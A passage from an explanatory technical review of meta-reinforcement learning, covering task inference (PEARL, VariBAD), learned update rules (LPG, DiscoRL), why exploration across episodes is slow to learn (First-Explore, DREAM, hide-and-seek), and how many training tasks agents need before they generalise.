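At the start of each episode, the agent draws one value of z from the current distribution and acts for the whole episode as if that value were correct. On a new task, the first draw comes from the prior. After the episode, the agent updates the distribution with the new experience and draws again. This extends Thompson sampling from bandit arms to whole tasks.

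PEARL's other advance was to reuse old data in meta-training. Most earlier methods, including RL² and MAML, were on-policy, meaning they learned only from experience collected with the current policy, then discarded it. Off-policy algorithms store experience and learn from it many times. They are awkward to combine with meta-learning because an agent facing a new task can adapt only from its own fresh experience, and an encoder trained on old data would be poorly suited to that.

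Rakelly and colleagues solved this by training the two parts of the agent on different data. The policy, and a second network that estimates future reward, train on all stored experience and treat z as part of the state. The encoder infers z only from recently collected experience. Performance dropped significantly when the encoder drew on all stored experience instead.

On six families of simulated running and walking tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer environment steps in meta-training than three on-policy methods, including RL² and MAML. Its final performance was also 50–100% better in five of the six families. Some of this gain comes from soft actor-critic, the efficient off-policy algorithm that PEARL builds on, rather than from task inference.

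The results are also weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks. In four of the families, the test tasks used new speeds, directions, goals or body parameters from the training range. The other two families had only two tasks each, forwards and backwards, so none could be held out for testing. Hoppmann and Scholz report that later researchers often use PEARL as a benchmark for their own methods.

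Another experiment tested exploration with a point robot that had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close. PEARL started to adapt after five episodes on average, and its meta-training took about 1 million steps, compared with 100 million for an earlier method. A version that kept a single best guess of z, with no uncertainty, failed. During meta-training, however, the agents received a reward that guided them towards the goal throughout, because training on many sparse-reward tasks from scratch is extremely difficult.

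### VariBAD: acting on uncertainty

Trying one guess per episode can be wasteful. Suppose the goal is in an unknown cell of a small grid. An agent that works like PEARL picks a possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the remaining cells systematically. To do that, it has to know every cell where the goal might still be, and a single guess does not contain this information.

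Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, therefore gave the policy the whole distribution over tasks. At each step t, it chooses an action according to

$$\pi\big(a_t\mid s_t,\;q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\big)$$

Here s_t is the state, m is the hidden description of the task, and q(m | τ_:t) is the agent's belief about m given its history so far. In practice the belief is a mean and a variance for each number in m, which a recurrent encoder updates after every step.

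During meta-training, a decoder network has to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial from m, including those still to come. This pushes the encoder to record whatever helps to predict the task. The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\Big[J+\lambda\sum_t\big(\mathbb{E}_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}[\log p(\tau\mid m)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)\big)\Big]$$

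J is the policy's expected return, and λ sets the weight of the prediction terms. The log term is higher when the decoder predicts well. The KL term measures how much the belief changes in one step, so a change that doesn't improve prediction lowers the objective. Without the decoder and its terms, VariBAD reduces to RL². The agent doesn't use the decoder on new tasks.

On a 5×5 grid with 15 steps per episode, a Bayes-optimal agent did as well from its second episode as an agent that knew where the goal was. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode, and an agent that acted on one guess about the goal's location at a time took six episodes. On simulated running tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well in the third. RL² scored lower than VariBAD on one of these tasks, and it learned more slowly and less stably.

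VariBAD adapts this quickly by relying heavily on its training distribution. On tasks from outside that distribution, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the inferred belief to be wrong and the policy to be unable to interpret a belief unlike those it trained with. In the grid, training never placed the goal next to the starting cell, so an agent given a task with the goal there would begin with a belief that almost rules out the correct location. They suggest that large decoder errors could indicate an unfamiliar task, and that the agent might then need further training.

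### Learning the update rule itself

Starting weights and task encoders contain knowledge about particular kinds of task. A learned update rule can leave such knowledge out. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a network called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) to decide how an agent's weights should change. The agent outputs its action probabilities and also a vector y of 30 numbers, to which the researchers assigned no meaning. After every 20 steps, LPG processes the agent's recent experience from the last step back to the first. For each step it outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent's weights θ then change in the direction

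$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\pi}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)\big]$$

A positive π̂ makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. The other term moves the agent's predictions towards the targets. In a hand-designed algorithm, people decide what the agent should predict, usually its future reward, and how to use the prediction. Here the outer loop learned both, and y ended up encoding something close to expected future reward.

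LPG's inputs are the reward, an end-of-episode marker, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It does not receive the observation or the identity of the chosen action, so it cannot memorise a map and can train agents in environments with entirely different observations and actions.

The outer loop trained 960 agents at a time in 15 types of toy environment, mostly small grids and chains of states with delayed rewards. It adjusted LPG to increase the reward the agents later earned. This took about 10 billion environment steps and a day on 16 cores of TPU-v2, an early Google AI chip. Each agent learned from scratch in one very long trial of 1 to 30 million steps. Beck and colleagues call this the many-shot setting, in contrast to the few-shot setting, where an agent has only a handful of episodes.

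The researchers then froze LPG and used it to train new agents on 57 Atari games. The agents beat human scores on 14 of them, although LPG had been learned in far simpler environments. Overall, LPG performed worse than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm that it had beaten on most of the toy environments, so the update rule had also specialised to some extent. Transfer improved as the researchers added toy environments, especially the chains with delayed rewards. However, they had picked the best version of LPG and its settings by its results on two of the Atari games, so the test wasn't entirely blind.

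### DiscoRL

The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies an article in *Nature*, describes a much larger version of this approach. A network again sets the targets for each agent's policy and for predictions without a fixed meaning, and the outer loop improves that network using the results of many agents. The team first trained a rule called Disco57 on the 57 Atari games, then trained Disco103 on Atari, the cartoon-style games of ProcGen and the 3D tasks of DMLab-30.

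Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, ahead of earlier hand-designed rules, according to *Paper Notes* (2026), an online summary of the article. The score is an average over the middle half of results, on a scale that usually puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1. Disco57 had trained on these same games, so the score is not evidence of transfer. The tests of transfer are ProcGen and DMLab-30, which were new to Disco57, and three environments that were new to both rules: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack, and Sokoban. The team reports that results across its benchmarks were competitive with or better than those of the best existing algorithms. The rule also worked for agents with larger networks and more data than it had trained with.

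The project page describes some of these tests as "zero-shot", meaning only that the rule stayed frozen. The agents still started from scratch in each environment and learned at length. *GREMLIN* (2026), a follow-up study on a much smaller budget, reports that agents trained for 20 to 200 million steps each during the discovery phase. It also reports that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34.2 billion steps of discovery, roughly 3.4 times as many as LPG. The amount of computation grew far more, because the agents learned from images. Disco103 used 2,048 cores of the newer TPUv3 for 60 hours, about 320 times LPG's core-hours.

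Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103 on small environments and got mixed results. Disco103 beat DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, by 0.94 to 0.77 in a continuous ball-catching game, where 1 is the best possible score. It lost by 0.73 to 0.96 in a tracking game. When Luo reversed the effect of the actions partway through training in another catching game, Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, but this advantage disappeared once DQN's store of old experience was the same size as Disco103's.

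Disco103 also has a memory that persists from one update to the next, so the rule itself adapts to the environment. With it, Disco103 learned a simple catching game well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after each update, Disco103 learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

Luo's hardest test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must make the right choice at every step to reach the only large reward. With 12 steps, random play would succeed about once in 4,096 episodes, or about three times in the 12,000 episodes that each run allowed. A2C found the reward in all 15 runs, while Disco103 missed it in four. Random play should miss it in only about one run in twenty, so Disco103's failures suggest that it sometimes settled on other behaviour too early. In a separate comparison, also with 12 steps, the two algorithms solved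 the task about equally often, so the evidence that Disco103 is weaker than A2C is not strong.

### Specialisation and transfer

The table compares the methods by what the outer loop learns. The figures for LPG and DiscoRL are the lengths of the agents' training runs during discovery.

| Method | Learned component | Experience used on one task | Broadest transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Whole adaptation procedure | One or two episodes in a maze | New tasks from the same family |
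| VariBAD | Task encoder and policy | Part of one episode | New tasks from the same family |
| PEARL | Task encoder and policy | Two episodes (400 steps) | New tasks from the same family |
| MAML | Starting weights | 4,000–8,000 steps per gradient step | New tasks from the same family |
| LPG | Update rule | 1–30 million steps | From toy environments to Atari |
| DiscoRL | Update rule | 20–200 million steps | From Atari and 3D tasks to NetHack, Crafter and Sokoban |

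The methods that transfer most widely also learn new tasks most slowly, largely because of what they carry over. A PEARL agent starts a new running task already able to run and only has to find out where to go. But its networks are built for a particular robot's sensors and joints, so it cannot attempt an Atari game. An agent that learns with DiscoRL can attempt almost any task, but it starts with random weights. The shortest training run during DiscoRL's discovery was 50,000 times as long as PEARL's two episodes.

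MAML falls between these extremes. Its gradient rule is as general as any hand-designed algorithm, but its starting weights work with only one format of observations and actions, and they speed up learning only if the new task resembles the meta-training tasks. On a very different task, MAML may still improve, but without the speedup that was the reason for meta-training.

The table records only what researchers have tested, so each method's actual limits may differ. The few-shot methods, for example, might transfer further after training on much broader sets of tasks. Direct comparisons are scarce, even among methods for learning update rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "severe lack of comparison" between these methods.

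## Why exploration across episodes takes long to learn

An agent needs a good exploration strategy to adapt within a few episodes, and some training runs produce one only very late or not at all. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) examined the behaviour of RL² agents by hand and saw them find a single goal square and then stop exploring.

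Exploration across episodes takes long to learn for two main reasons. First, random behaviour may hardly ever reach the reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Second, exploring may increase reward only if the agent can already use what it finds, and it can learn to do that only by exploring.

### Rare discovery

Suppose a task gives a reward only after six correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 episodes, and has a 37% chance of no success in its first 4,096. If the task requires ten correct choices in a row, the agent succeeds about once in a million episodes.

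Learning to adapt is harder still if the correct sequence differs from task to task. The agent must then find the sequence in one episode and repeat it in the next, and random behaviour does both in only about one in 16.8 million two-episode trials. Training can make some progress before that happens, since a single success also earns a reward. But an agent that rarely finds a reward gets little practice at remembering which sequence earned it.

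Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behaviour can be before training fails to pick it up. They trained small language models on text puzzles that lasted one episode each. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent still has to adapt within the episode. In a typical puzzle, a key normally opens a chest four times out of five, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a second tool works. After two failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is 57%, and the agent should switch tools.

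The researchers wrote all the pretraining data, so they controlled how often the models switched tools before reinforcement learning began. The training algorithm had a model play each puzzle several times and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so the researchers estimated in advance how many groups would contain at least one win by switching. The chance that a model learned to switch during a run was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

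When the pretraining data showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it within 102,400 attempts. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many attempts. One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 random seeds, but splitting the same budget into eight short runs produced at least one success for only 3 of 10 seeds. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training set-up, and a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold.

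In the runs that failed, training also reduced the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and training kept rewarding the models for using it.

### Exploring and using the findings

Now suppose the agent can easily find useful information but has to give up some reward to get it. A trial has three episodes. Exploring reduces the reward by 0.2 in the first episode and increases it by 1 in each later episode with probability q, the chance that the agent makes proper use of what it found. The expected benefit of exploring is −0.2 + 2q, so training favours it only if q is above 0.1. With a cross-episode discount of 0.6, the benefit is −0.2 + 0.6q + 0.36q, and the threshold rises to about 0.21.

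At the start of training, q may be close to zero because the agent has had no practice. Exploring then lowers the total reward, so training makes the agent explore less, which leaves it with fewer chances to raise q. Training therefore moves the agent away from a strategy that would eventually earn it up to 1.8 more reward per trial.

How long this lasts depends heavily on the starting value of q. If the agent explores with probability e, its expected advantage over an agent that never explores is

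$$J=e\,(2q-0.2)$$

The gradient of J with respect to q is 2e, so an agent that rarely explores is also slow to learn to use what it finds. Suppose gradient ascent adjusts e and q together with equal step sizes. Each depends on a single weight, as in the earlier running robot example, and e starts at 50%.

| Starting value of q | Lowest value of e | Time until e is back at 50% (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
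| 5% | 45% | 1 |
| 2% | 15% | 6 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 300 |

Halving the starting skill from 2% to 1% makes the recovery take about 50 times as long. The reward hardly changes for most of that time, then rises steeply. Exploration always recovers in this calculation because the gradients are exact. A real agent learns from samples, so it could stop exploring altogether by chance. At the low point in the last row, only about one in five batches of 100 trials would include any exploration.

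Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters only to maximise reward on three-armed bandits and small grid worlds, and it still learned to explore. On the bandits it scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the best arm. Exploration disappeared when each task lasted only one episode or when the model's memory was too short.

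However, all of the training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random, so it contained plenty of exploration regardless of what the model had learned. The model could therefore learn to use what exploration revealed without first choosing to explore. An agent that learns from its own behaviour is not guaranteed to get data with that much exploration.

Rentschler and Roberts also set the cross-episode discount to zero, so that an action got no credit for rewards in later episodes. Exploring would then never be worthwhile in the three-episode example, whatever the value of q. Their agents still explored on the bandits and lost little reward. They attribute this to variation in the network's choices when it has little evidence, which unintentionally resembles Thompson sampling. This variation helped less in the grid world, where an episode takes many steps. The agents scored 0.41 there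 without credit for later episodes and 0.67 with it.

### First-Explore: separate policies for exploring and exploiting

In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2024) built three sets of tasks in which the agent must give up reward early to earn more later.

The simplest task is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms' average payouts vary around zero, but the best of them usually pays well over 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, for a total of exactly 50. Norman and Clune then lowered the first arm's payout to 0, so that trying other arms no longer meant giving up a certain reward. The average RL² score rose from 56.1 to 117.9, even though the new version offers less reward.

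In the treasure rooms, the agent moves blindly around a 9×9 grid that contains eight hidden objects. It has ten episodes of nine steps. Two thirds of the objects are traps, and an agent that steps on an unknown object loses 1 point on average. A treasure is worth 1 point on average and stays in the same place in every later episode. With nine episodes left, visiting a new object is worth −1 + 9q/3 points on average to an agent that returns to known treasures with probability q and never returns to a trap. Exploring therefore raises the expected score only if q is above one third, a much higher threshold than in the three-episode example.

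Ray Maze is a 3D maze with three visible goals. Each goal has a 30% chance of being worth 1 point and is otherwise worth −1. The agent has four episodes and can collect one goal in each. A first visit loses 0.4 points on average, so exploring raises the expected total only if the agent's probability q of returning to a good goal in each of the three remaining episodes is above about 0.44.

First-Explore trains two policies, which share a network except for its last layer. The exploring policy plays an episode, and the exploiting policy then plays one with all the exploring episodes so far in its memory. Training reinforces an exploiting episode if it at least matches the best return so far in the trial. It reinforces an exploring episode if the exploiting episode that follows sets a new best. The exploring policy's own reward doesn't count, so training no longer penalises an informative episode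 for its low reward. After training, the researchers choose the number of exploring episodes that gives the highest total reward, which was two in the treasure rooms.

The table gives average total rewards over five training runs. The easier treasure rooms have no traps, and the agent has six episodes in them.

| Method | Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | Bandit, first arm pays 0 | Treasure rooms with traps | Treasure rooms without traps | Ray Maze |
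|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0.00 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |

In Ray Maze, no agent can average more than 0.64. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which avoids every trap but also misses every treasure. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because both did poorly even on the easy version.

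HyperX adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and gradually reduces it to zero. The bonus helps agents make discoveries that would otherwise be rare, but once it is gone, an agent that still can't use what it finds has a reason to stop exploring. In the treasure rooms, HyperX agents ended up mostly standing still. Training them for ten times as long delayed this but didn't prevent it.

First-Explore also beat its rivals on the easy versions, so part of its lead probably comes from other differences, such as a training algorithm that Norman and Clune devised for it. The change in each rival's score between the two versions of a task is better evidence for the trap. First-Explore trained for longer than its rivals on two of the three sets of tasks, although Norman and Clune report that the rivals had stopped improving, and they don't claim that First-Explore needs less training.

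First-Explore's exploring policy learns to help only the next exploiting episode, so it may not plan a search over several episodes. Its training also does not discourage harm. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef whose experiments with a new recipe endanger people in the kitchen. They suggest that AdA's training tasks may not have required it to sacrifice reward in one episode to earn more in later ones, since its developers reported that it always maximised the return of the current episode.

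### DREAM: separate objectives

The same trap can appear when exploring loses no reward. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020), Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues studied trials in which the first episode is only for exploration and its reward doesn't count. In their simplest example, each episode is a single choice. One action in the first episode reveals which task the agent is in, and the others reveal nothing. In the next episode, each task has a different correct action.

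Suppose there are eight actions and eight tasks, and the agent acts at random a tenth of the time. If it doesn't yet favour the revealing action, it takes that action about once in 80 trials, and sees the information for any particular task about once in 640. It then still has to try the correct one of eight actions in the second episode. Until it has learned how to use the information, the revealing action looks no better than the others and may look worse, so the agent doesn't learn to take it more often. Liu and colleagues found that a simple version of RL² learned very slowly at first, then faster once it valued the revealing action most.

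Their method, DREAM, breaks the dependence by giving each training task an identification number. The exploiting policy learns from a description z that an encoder computes from this number, so it can practise using information before the agent has learned to find any. A penalty on the amount of information in z makes the encoder drop details that don't help to earn reward. The exploring policy then learns to recover z from its own experience. Its reward at each step is

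$$r_t=\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t})-c$$

Here τ_:t is the agent's experience up to step t, q is a decoder's estimate of how likely z is given that experience, and c is a small penalty per step. The reward is high when a step reveals something new and useful about the task, whether or not the agent can use it yet. A new task has no meaningful identification number, so the exploiting policy uses the decoder's estimate instead.

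Liu and colleagues prove that the policies that maximise these two objectives also earn the highest possible reward, provided the exploration episode is long enough and the networks are expressive enough. They also prove that DREAM needs far fewer samples than the simple version of RL² in the single-choice example and a generalisation of it. The ratio of RL²'s sample count to DREAM's grows linearly with the number of tasks and exponentially with episode length.

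They also tested DREAM on tasks with more complicated exploration:

- In one grid world, four coloured buses lead to different corners in each task, and a map shows where each one goes. DREAM learned to visit the map first and then take the right bus. An RL² variant never learned to use the map or the buses and simply walked to the goal.
- In a cooking task, the agent has to find out which ingredient is in each fridge. DREAM was close to the best possible score, both on the training tasks and on the single one of 64 tasks that the researchers held out. The RL² variant earned 3.8 times less.
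- In a 3D room, a sign behind a barrier names the colour of the object to collect. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The agents that learned exploring and exploiting together stayed away from all the objects, because picking the wrong one costs a point.

These results come from three training runs per method. PEARL guesses a task and acts on the guess, which fails here for a different reason. An agent that knew the task would never need to read a map or a sign, so no guess leads PEARL to read one.

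Some recent work still separates exploring from exploiting. Grigsby and colleagues tested an agent on robot manipulation. Its exploration mode visits new parts of the workspace in every episode, while its reward-following mode largely repeats the first attempt. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, train language models with a single objective across episodes. A pretrained language model can already make some use of notes about earlier attempts, so its q may start above the threshold.

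### When the agent already has the information

*Task-Specific Exploration in Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Task Reconstruction* (Stoican, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptation was harder than researchers had assumed, even when the agent had full task information. This suggests that finding information is only part of the difficulty. The published code includes a test in which the agent skips the exploration phase and learns from true task descriptions on a fixed set of tasks. To help the policy adapt, the researchers added a learned "meta-reward", an extra training signal that encourages adaptation, and policies trained with it did adapt to new tasks.

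In the three-episode example, this means that q stays low however well the agent explores, so better exploration alone would not help. Liu and colleagues found the opposite problem in their cooking task, where the rival method IMPORT succeeded when it was given the task's identification number and failed without it. Whether an agent is held back by finding information or by using it therefore depends on the tasks, and researchers can test this by giving the agent the information directly.

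### Late strategies in hide-and-seek

The best-documented sequence of behaviours emerging late in training comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning rather than meta-reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored a point when all of them were out of sight, and seekers scored when they could see at least one hider. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

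At first the agents only ran away and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away before building. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers surprised the researchers by learning to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box as well.

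About 270 million episodes therefore passed between the defence against ramps and the next new strategy. Each episode lasted 240 steps, so that gap alone amounts to about 65 billion simulated steps. A test at 200 million episodes would have shown no sign of box riding, so tests of a partly trained agent can miss strategies that it learns later.

Some of the delay in hide-and-seek has a cause similar to the trap in meta-reinforcement learning, in that one skill is useless until another is learned. Seekers gain nothing from climbing shelter walls until the hiders build shelters, and hiders gain nothing from locking ramps away until the seekers use them to climb. But each team's learning changes the problem the other team faces, whereas in meta-reinforcement learning the tasks can stay the same throughout, and a single agent has to learn both skills.

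The amount of data in each training update also affected learning. With the default batch size of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach a stable defence against ramps. Halving the batch size barely changed that number, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached that defence. Fewer strategies appeared when the starting layouts varied less.

The reward didn't reliably reflect these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against box riding, probably because small teams often didn't have time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

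A pretrained agent can skip much of this sequence. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits the game with one hider and one seeker, using an agent that can reason about past rounds and revise its approach. Similar tool-use strategies appeared without the long search from scratch. However, this comparison doesn't count the experience that went into pretraining, and the game is simpler than the original, which had teams of up to three.

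### Plateaus and random seeds

When performance plateaus for a long time and then improves suddenly, two identical training set-ups can look very different. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine puzzle rules in 210 runs. The agent learned to switch tools on none of the rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on only some in 19. In one run the agent never tried the second tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of switching after failures.

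Norman and Clune's runs also split into groups. Four of the five RL² bandit runs got stuck and scored 50 each, which means the fifth scored about 80. In Ray Maze, four of the five HyperX runs hardly moved, and the other earned a modest reward.

Sudden gains also occur in language-model pretraining, which involves no exploration. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) presents evidence that new abilities appear randomly across seeds and training steps. But sudden changes can be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines network components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. For six training configurations with three seeds each, the point when these components appeared varied little between seeds.

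Meta-reinforcement learning studies often use too few runs to tell these cases apart. Liu and colleagues used three per method, and Norman and Clune used five. If each run has a one-in-five chance of escaping a plateau, no run will escape in about half of three-run sets and about a third of five-run sets.

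## How many training tasks an agent needs before it generalises

An agent that has learned to explore and use what it finds may be able to do so only on the tasks it practised. If meta-training repeats the same four mazes, the weights can store all four maps, and the agent needs to explore only long enough to tell which maze it is in. Its second attempt will be much better than its first, just as if it had learned the maze from scratch, so only a test on a fifth maze would show whether it can learn a new one.

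Training can produce two kinds of agent. A recogniser identifies which known task it faces and applies a stored answer, while a learner works out the task from the evidence, without stored answers. Both adapt with frozen weights. Researchers often call recognition "memorising" and reserve "generalising" for learning.

### Why more tasks favour learning

Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses using only two coins, one that lands heads 25% of the time and one that lands heads 75% of the time. After 12 heads in 20 tosses, the odds are 81 to 1 that this is the 75% coin, so a recogniser predicts heads with probability 0.74. A learner that allows for any coin uses the formula from earlier, (H + 1)/(H + T + 2), and predicts 0.59. On the training coins the recogniser is usually closer to the truth, so training favours it.

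On a fair coin, which was not in training, the learner's prediction approaches 0.5 as the number of tosses grows. The recogniser usually assigns nearly all the probability to one of its two training coins, and so predicts about 0.25 or 0.75 however long the trial lasts. The tally rule in the earlier bandit example failed in the same way, because it was trained on only two bandits.

If training uses 1,000 coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the recogniser and the learner both predict a 0.59 chance of heads after seeing 12 heads in 20 tosses. Neighbouring coins differ by only 0.001, and telling them apart would take roughly 250,000 tosses, so a stored list of coins hardly helps in a short trial. The recogniser must store 1,000 numbers, while the learner needs only its formula. Recognition is useful and takes little storage when there are few tasks, but with many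 tasks it takes a lot of storage for almost no gain.

### From memorising to learning in image classification

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, looked for the point where this switch happens. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own way and shuffled the labels, so that a 3 might be labelled as a 7. They trained a transformer, a type of network that can use its whole input, to predict an image's label from the series of labelled images before it.

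With few training tasks, the network memorised them all, so it was as accurate on the first image in a series as on later ones. With more tasks, its accuracy improved over the series, but only on tasks from training. It improved on new tasks only when it was large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks. The resulting learning procedure was fairly general. After training on digits alone, the network labelled 62% of clothing images correctly once it had seen 99 examples, matching a network trained on clothing. But it labelled only 19% of small colour photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

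The size of the network's memory predicted success better than its number of weights. A recurrent network, the type used in RL², scored 25% on new digit tasks, compared with 74% for the transformer. A learner has to keep in memory everything it has found out about the current task, so a small memory can prevent learning no matter how many training tasks there are.

Adding tasks also made training slower. In one typical run, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 updates and then fell sharply. During this plateau, the error on new tasks rose because the network was learning small accidental patterns in its training data. More tasks lengthened the plateau, and larger batches shortened it. Runs that combined many tasks with small batches were still on the plateau when training stopped at 50,000 updates. With a fixed training budget, the useful number of tasks therefore has an upper limit as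 well as a lower one.

Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label order in part of every batch. The network could easily memorise that part, and it went on to learn even when that part was large. Memorising can therefore be a step towards learning, at least when the training data are also varied enough.

### Generalisation that later fades

Training can also shift a model from learning back to recognition. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this in three prediction problems: drawing balls from urns with unknown contents (the coin is the simplest case), fitting straight-line relationships, and classifying items. For each problem they worked out the predictions of an ideal recogniser, which knows the exact list of training tasks, and of an ideal learner, which knows only the distribution behind the list.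 Transformers behaved like one or the other, or like a mixture of the two during the transition.

The researchers explain the mixture as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favour of recognition are

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

ΔL is the recogniser's advantage in accuracy on the training tasks. The last term measures how much more complex the recogniser is, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network behaves like the simpler learner. As N increases, the accuracy term grows relative to the complexity term, and the network starts to rely on its stored list. Its predictions then improve on training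 tasks but worsen on new ones.

With only those three constants fitted for each problem, the formula's estimate of the mixture had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the measured one. Setting η to zero gives the time at which recognition takes over:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The time for which generalisation lasts grows faster than the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, for example, halving the recogniser's accuracy advantage would make generalisation last four times as long. It could last indefinitely if there were so many tasks that the two predictors almost agreed, as with the 1,000 coins. Wider networks memorised more readily, so a larger network may need more tasks to generalise.

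*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports two thresholds in a similar problem. Transformers predicted sequences of ten symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, and each task had its own table of these probabilities. The networks memorised the tables when trained on fewer than about 94, but learned to estimate the table from the sequence itself when trained on more. Between about 94 and 7,000 tables, they eventually switched from estimating to memorising.

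The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because the change takes too long to observe near that number. Gibson and colleagues found that the ability lasts for a time roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tables. By that formula, it lasts 36 times as long with 6,000 tables as with 1,000. They attribute the upper threshold to the network's limited capacity to store tables.

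The researchers also found that the network uses different circuits for recognition and learning. The recognition circuit averages over the sequence to form a summary of which table is in use. When they replaced this summary with one from another sequence, the network predicted according to that sequence's table.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops first. The researchers trained 64 networks with different starting weights on the same 94 tables. Some soon learned the general method, and others had not learned it after 50,000 updates. Slowing the development of the learning circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which table was in use, which made memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. The tasks were the same throughout, so the threshold depends on the training method as well as the task family. Methods such as DREAM, which give the agent each training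 task's identity, could therefore raise the number of training tasks needed, although DREAM also limits how much of that information the policy receives.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives an exact formula for how training and test errors change over time, but only for a network with a single, simplified layer. For larger networks, researchers still have to find by experiment how many training tasks are needed before the network generalises.

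### The range of tasks

Generalisation depends on more than the number of training tasks. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained world models, which are networks that predict what an agent will observe after each action. Their first experiment used cart-poles, simulated carts that balance a pole, with different gravity, masses and pole lengths. They compared models trained on 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 cart-poles, with a similar amount of data for each model.

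The model trained on one cart-pole did not adapt at all. The model trained on four recognised those four but did much worse on new ones. Sixteen cart-poles from a wide range of settings gave about the same results as 8,000 from a narrow range. Training on 8,000 from the wide range worked far better than either. That model needed more observations, though, and overtook the four-cart-pole model only after more than ten steps.

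Over-training also hurt generalisation when there were few environments. An early version of the four-cart-pole model was less accurate than the final version on its training cart-poles, but considerably more accurate on new ones. This fits the account of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which a network relies more on its stored answers as they become more accurate.

A second experiment used images from random mazes. Every training set had 320 million frames, but the sets differed in the number of mazes and the length of each recorded walk. The table shows next-frame prediction accuracy on a scale where a 3-point increase roughly halves the squared error.

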